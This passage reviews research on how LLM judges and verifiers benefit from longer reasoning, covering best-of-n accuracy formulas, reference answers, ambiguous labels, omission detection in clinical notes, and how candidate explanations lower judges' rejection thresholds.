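These budget studies measure how much verification improves a solver's final answers, which can be very different from how accurate the judge is. When a judge chooses among several candidates, the final accuracy is

r + m × j

where r is the share of problems on which every candidate is right, m is the share with both right and wrong candidates, and j is how often the judge picks a right one on those mixed problems. If all the candidates are wrong, the judge cannot help.

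Suppose a solver's candidate answers are all correct on 60% of problems (r) and a mix of correct and incorrect on another 20% (m). If longer thinking raises the judge's accuracy on the mixed problems (j) from 70% to 90%, which would be a very large gain on a judging benchmark, the solver's final accuracy rises only from 74% to 78%. JudgeBench consists only of mixed problems, so it measures something close to j. A study that reports final answers shows a smaller gain from the same improvement because it also counts all the problems on which the judge's choice made no difference.

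In the programming system, a perfect judge choosing among the eight programs would have reached about 54%. Choosing based on one verdict per program scored 11 points lower, and using eight verdicts per program recovered about five of those points.

Voting further reduces the judge's contribution, because the most common answer is often already right. A judge improves on voting only if it correctly overrules the majority more often than it overrules a majority that was right. Even if longer thinking greatly improves a judge, a developer might do better to spend the same money on another solution.

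These studies also do little to vary the length of each judgment. Singhi and colleagues and Montgomery and colleagues varied the number of checks, while Dip and colleagues chose when to check. Their results are relevant to how to allocate a solver's budget, but they don't show how judging accuracy changes with the number of reasoning tokens the judge itself uses.

Voting works only when different attempts can produce the same answer. Two correct proofs or programs are rarely identical, so counting them doesn't help, which is why Zhang, Guo and colleagues relied on a judge. A supervisor who has one piece of work to approve or reject can't use voting either. In these cases j matters much more, and we can infer little about the value of verification from its low value on problems with short numerical answers.

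## Why would judging gain less from thinking than solving does?

Solvers keep improving on hard problems as they think longer, while many judges stop improving after a few thousand tokens or fewer. Some of this difference may come from the choice of tests, since the two roles haven't been compared directly. The rest could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

### The judge solves the problem again

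A judge without a reference answer can solve the problem itself and pick the candidate that matches its own answer. Let p be the chance that it solves the problem, and suppose it guesses whenever it fails. Its pairwise accuracy is then

p + (1 − p)/2

Each extra percentage point of solving accuracy adds only half a point of judging accuracy, because the judge already guessed right on half of the problems it couldn't solve.

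A failed attempt can also land on the same wrong answer as the wrong candidate, and the judge then picks that candidate with confidence. If this happens in a share m of failed attempts, accuracy is

p + (1 − p)(1 − m)/2

Suppose longer thinking raises p from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Role | Accuracy | Gain in points | Corrected for guessing | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 40% → 60% | 20 | 0.40 → 0.60 | One third |
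| Judge, m = 0 | 70% → 80% | 10 | 0.40 → 0.60 | One third |
| Judge, m = 0.5 | 55% → 70% | 15 | 0.10 → 0.40 | One third |

Re-solving can therefore explain why a judge gains fewer raw points than a solver, but not why it would gain less after the correction for guessing. When m is 0.5, the judge's corrected gain is larger than the solver's. The share of errors removed is the same in every row because the judge's error rate, (1 − p)(1 + m)/2, is a fixed multiple of the solver's, 1 − p. If m stays constant, a judge that re-solves the problem stops improving only when it stops improving as a solver.

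But m may not stay constant. Longer thinking probably fixes careless slips first, which leaves the problems where one particular wrong answer is tempting. If m rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the judge's accuracy rises from 61% to only 68%, compared with 74% if m had stayed at 0.3. In this example, thinking removes a third of the solver's errors and less than a fifth of the judge's.

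*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest data on how solving and judging abilities are related. It covers 37 models and nine sets of problems, from logic puzzles to general knowledge. To verify an answer, a model reasoned in writing and then marked it correct or incorrect. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate verifiers, and problem sets that were easier to solve were also easier to verify.

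Re-solving would produce that result, but so would any ability that solving and judging share. Lu and colleagues didn't vary the amount of thinking, so their correlations can't show whether solvers and judges gain equally from more of it.

Their results on similar models fit the role of m in the formula. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own. Models that were better at solving also accepted more of their own wrong answers, perhaps because a strong model's remaining mistakes are ones it makes every time. When m is 0.5, a judge that solves fewer than a third of the problems does worse than chance in a pairwise test. This may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below 50% on JudgeBench pairs it had written itself.

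On some tasks, checking an answer takes less work than finding it. A completed Sudoku grid needs 27 checks (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes), however hard the puzzle was to solve. Lu and colleagues found that verification was more accurate relative to solving on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on science and general knowledge questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. When checking takes less work, a judge can finish early and doesn't need a larger thinking budget, even if a solver would still benefit from one.

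The errors judges make on proofs and programs suggest that they aren't re-solving the problem. A judge that accepted only answers matching its own would mostly err by rejecting right answers, because it would accept a wrong one only if it had made the same mistake. But the judges of olympiad steps and contest programs mostly erred by accepting faulty work. Proofs and programs have no single final answer to match, so these judges probably followed the candidate's solution instead of working independently.

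### A reference answer does the work

Several of the results showing little or no gain from more thinking came from judges that could see a correct answer or proof. If having that reference made the extra reasoning unnecessary, more thinking should help when judges don't have one.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge olympiad proofs without references, using three different prompts. Human experts had graded the same proofs. The researchers scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs it accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort had the highest average, 87.7%. Neither Gemini nor GPT-5.2 did better at high effort.

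Higher effort made the judges more consistent. Naik and colleagues ran each judge three times on every proof and measured how often all three verdicts agreed. Gemini at low effort was the least consistent of the frontier settings, although it was the most accurate. Extra reasoning can evidently make verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate, in which case some of the judge's mistakes also become more consistent.

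This result counts against the idea that removing the reference is enough for more effort to improve judging, but the average across prompts may hide a gain. One prompt required a strict step-by-step evaluation and led judges to reject many correct proofs. The largest drop in score, about 27 points, was for GPT-5.2 at high effort. A judge that thinks longer under such an instruction may find more supposed faults. Low effort also includes some reasoning, so scores may rise fastest at levels of reasoning below it.

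References seem to matter for the choice of model. Without one, Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.6%, about 11 points behind the best setting. Grayzel found that the best cheap judges matched frontier models when they had a reference proof, and suggests that the reference replaces work the judge would otherwise have to do. The two studies aren't fully comparable, since Grayzel counted grades of 6 and 7 out of 7 as passes, while Naik and colleagues mostly counted only 7.

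### The judge lacks knowledge, a clear standard or reliable labels

Thinking can help a judge work out what follows from what it knows, but it can't supply a missing fact or reveal how the labelers weighed one merit against another. If missing information of either kind limits the judge, its accuracy should stay flat as the thinking budget grows and rise when it receives that information. Written safety rubrics raised accuracy in this way in Jayarao and colleagues' experiment.

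Research proposals are hard to judge because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs labelled by experienced researchers. The paper estimates that such researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

Fable 5 improved with effort, contrary to what missing knowledge alone would predict. Baig and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. None of the other four models in this test improved in both formats.

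The gain in the main format is only about 11 pairs. A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of samples, and these pairs are not fully independent because one proposal can appear in up to ten of them. The similar gain in the second format offers some reassurance, but it comes from the same pairs and labels.

Noisy labels would make any gain look smaller. Suppose the labels and the researchers who checked them are each right with probability r, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 0.77 when r is about 0.87. This much noise would shrink a measured improvement by about a quarter, but a perfect judge would still score 87%, so noise alone can't explain a score of 60%.

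Unclear standards are a more serious obstacle. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a more careful reading could fix. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Thinking longer about the two texts doesn't show a model whose expectations and weights the label reflects.

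When both proposals addressed the same question, the models also often justified their choices by how well each proposal answered it, although the rubric had asked them not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 pairs, so the improvement amounts to about three more correct judgments.

A reader's comment on the *TASTE* post objects that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The average length of a judgment in the effort test ranged from roughly 500 to 5,000 tokens, so a much larger budget might help. Web search would address a different problem, a lack of knowledge.

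Fable 5 scored only slightly above chance. None of the other frontier models that Baig and colleagues tested at maximum effort, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored clearly better than guessing, so a high effort setting alone doesn't produce this kind of judgment.

### The judge asks too broad a question

A solving task usually specifies what to find, but a judging task is often an open question, such as whether anything is wrong with a piece of work, so the judge must decide what to check. It can use a large thinking budget on the wrong checks and still miss the error.

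Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, show how much the question can matter. They tested judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes, which are supposed to record what a patient and doctor said. Each pair contains a clean note and a copy with one known error. The copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters something in the other 202.

Eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge can compare an added statement with the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to check. Physicians may not share this weakness, since in a separate study of planted errors they caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

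Voting, rewording and most automated prompt optimization changed how readily the judges flagged omissions, but did not make them useful for detecting omissions in single notes. It worked better to split the task into two steps, with the judge first listing the facts established in the transcript and then checking whether each one appeared in the note.

| Method | Notes with omissions that it flagged | False alarms |
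|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that asks for the same procedure | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt cost roughly a tenth as much per note, so the amount of computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. About a third of the recovery came from having the list, and the rest came from giving a separate verdict on each fact. Both methods still missed most omissions, and neither could handle a fact that was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere in the note.

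Voting also spends more tokens, and it failed here because every vote answered the same open question. Longer reasoning would probably fail for the same reason unless it led the judge to write the list on its own. If the judge began doing that only at a certain budget, its performance might stay flat for a long time as the budget grew, then improve suddenly.

Naik and colleagues found a similar problem in proof grading. They read cases in which GPT-OSS-120B had accepted a flawed proof. In some, the model had repeated the invalid step and approved it. In others, it had supplied a missing argument itself and given the proof credit for it. The researchers used a coding agent to search for general prompts that would prevent such mistakes. Under one prompt, the judge had to repair the proof, then fail it if the repair was more than trivial.

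With twelve of these prompts combined, GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 known errors, compared with 108 for the strictest prompt alone. The model therefore had the mathematical ability to find nearly all of them. But a judge must also accept correct proofs, and some of the prompts rejected up to 37% of those. The search also used these same 140 errors, which biases the figure of 137 upward.

The researchers then tuned a more balanced set that combined twelve calls and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. On one of the three collections of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, although the tuning used a different model. Twelve calls use more tokens than one, but they also run different checks, which may be why this method worked when majority votes over identical checks did little for proofs.

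### The candidate's explanation sways the judge

A solver starts with only the problem, while a judge often reads somebody else's argument for an answer. If the argument is wrong but fluent, the judge may follow it and use its reasoning to confirm the mistake. If so, hiding the argument should help the judge reject wrong answers.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges mark answers with and without seeing the reasoning that produced them. The table shows results for answers written by Qwen3-8B. Its answers were correct 23.2% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and 94.0% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

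| Judge and test | Accuracy, answer only → with reasoning | Answers accepted, answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.2% → 33.2% | 57.8% → 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Natural Questions | 63.4% → 76.2% | 55.8% → 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Natural Questions | 75.8% → 84.0% | 43.0% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 75.2% → 94.6% | 74.0% → 99.0% |

The reasoning misled the weak judge on factual questions, while the two stronger judges used it to find errors. Qwen3-8B's improvement on GSM8K mostly doesn't reflect better judging, because a judge that accepted every answer there would score 94.0%. All of the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning.

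Fluency seems to be part of the cause. When Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61%, although the answers were the same. Inserting such statements at the end lowered it only to 86%.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect judges on questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. Across 14 judges, plausible explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Explanations designed to persuade were no more effective on average than plain ones.

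Such a fall can happen in more than one way. Suppose a judge gives each answer a private plausibility score and accepts those above a threshold. If an explanation lowers the threshold, the judge accepts more wrong answers and more right ones. If the explanation makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, the judge loses discrimination, and no change in the threshold will restore it. Signal detection theory separates the two effects:

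discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

threshold = [z(W) + z(R)] / 2

W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R is the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applied to the average rates across the 14 judges, the formulas give the following:

| Measure | No explanation | Plain explanation |
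|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (W) | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected (R) | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Threshold | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The judges' threshold for accepting an answer fell, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed. Cai and colleagues reach the same result when they calculate the measures for each judge and then average them. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more right answers, which nearly made up for the extra wrong ones.

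A lower approval threshold is a serious fault in a judge that must accept or reject a single piece of work. It matters less in a pairwise comparison, because explanations that make both answers look better by the same amount don't change which one ranks higher. Persuasive explanations therefore help explain why verifiers pass faulty work more than why pairwise accuracy levels off. A developer can also correct the threshold with a stricter prompt or a different cut-off score, without increasing the thinking budget.

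The same study offers some evidence that judges don't simply re-solve the question. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly, but rejected only 84% of deliberately wrong answers, and 77% when those answers came with persuasive explanations. When they accepted a wrong answer, it was often to a question they could answer correctly themselves.

Telling judges to answer the question themselves before judging raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13% on average, though the effect varied between models. When judges were asked to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither test varied the length of the reasoning, and Tu and colleagues' judges gave their verdicts without any reasoning. Long private reasoning might protect a judge from a misleading explanation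 by giving it time to check the argument, or it might give the judge more time to repeat the argument to itself.

### Models practise solving more than judging

Developers reward long reasoning mainly when it leads to a correct solution. A model may therefore have learned to use 10,000 tokens to try other methods, check its work and recover from mistakes, but not to judge two finished answers. If lack of practice is the cause, training the model to judge should make its judging accuracy rise more steeply with its thinking budget.

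The available results give this idea limited support, because training judges has mostly raised their accuracy both with and without reasoning rather than increasing the gain from reasoning. Practice at solving also carries over to judging. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training, which raised average solving accuracy by 35.4% in the Qwen3 family. The trained models were more useful for verifying answers from other model families, but less useful for verifying their own.

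Judging may appear to gain less from thinking partly because some solvers already judge their own work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A solver with a larger budget can use it to find and correct its own mistakes, so part of its gain from thinking comes from judging, and a second check by the same model has fewer mistakes left to find.

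Researchers could separate lack of practice from the other causes by training one copy of a model to solve a set of problems and another to judge answers to them, using equal computation. They would then test both copies in both roles, on new problems and at several token limits. If lack of practice is the cause, each copy should gain most from thinking in the role it has practised. If judges mostly re-solve the problem, the copy trained to solve should also improve as a judge, and thinking should remove about the same share of its errors in both roles. If the judge lacks information or the labels are unreliable, neither copy's judging should improve much with a larger thinking budget.

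Two changes that require no training would test the remaining causes. Giving the untrained model a list of specific checks would show whether it just needed a more specific question. Hiding the candidates' explanations would show how much they had misled it. If either change gave the untrained model the same gain from thinking as judge training did, lack of practice would not be needed to explain why judging gains less.
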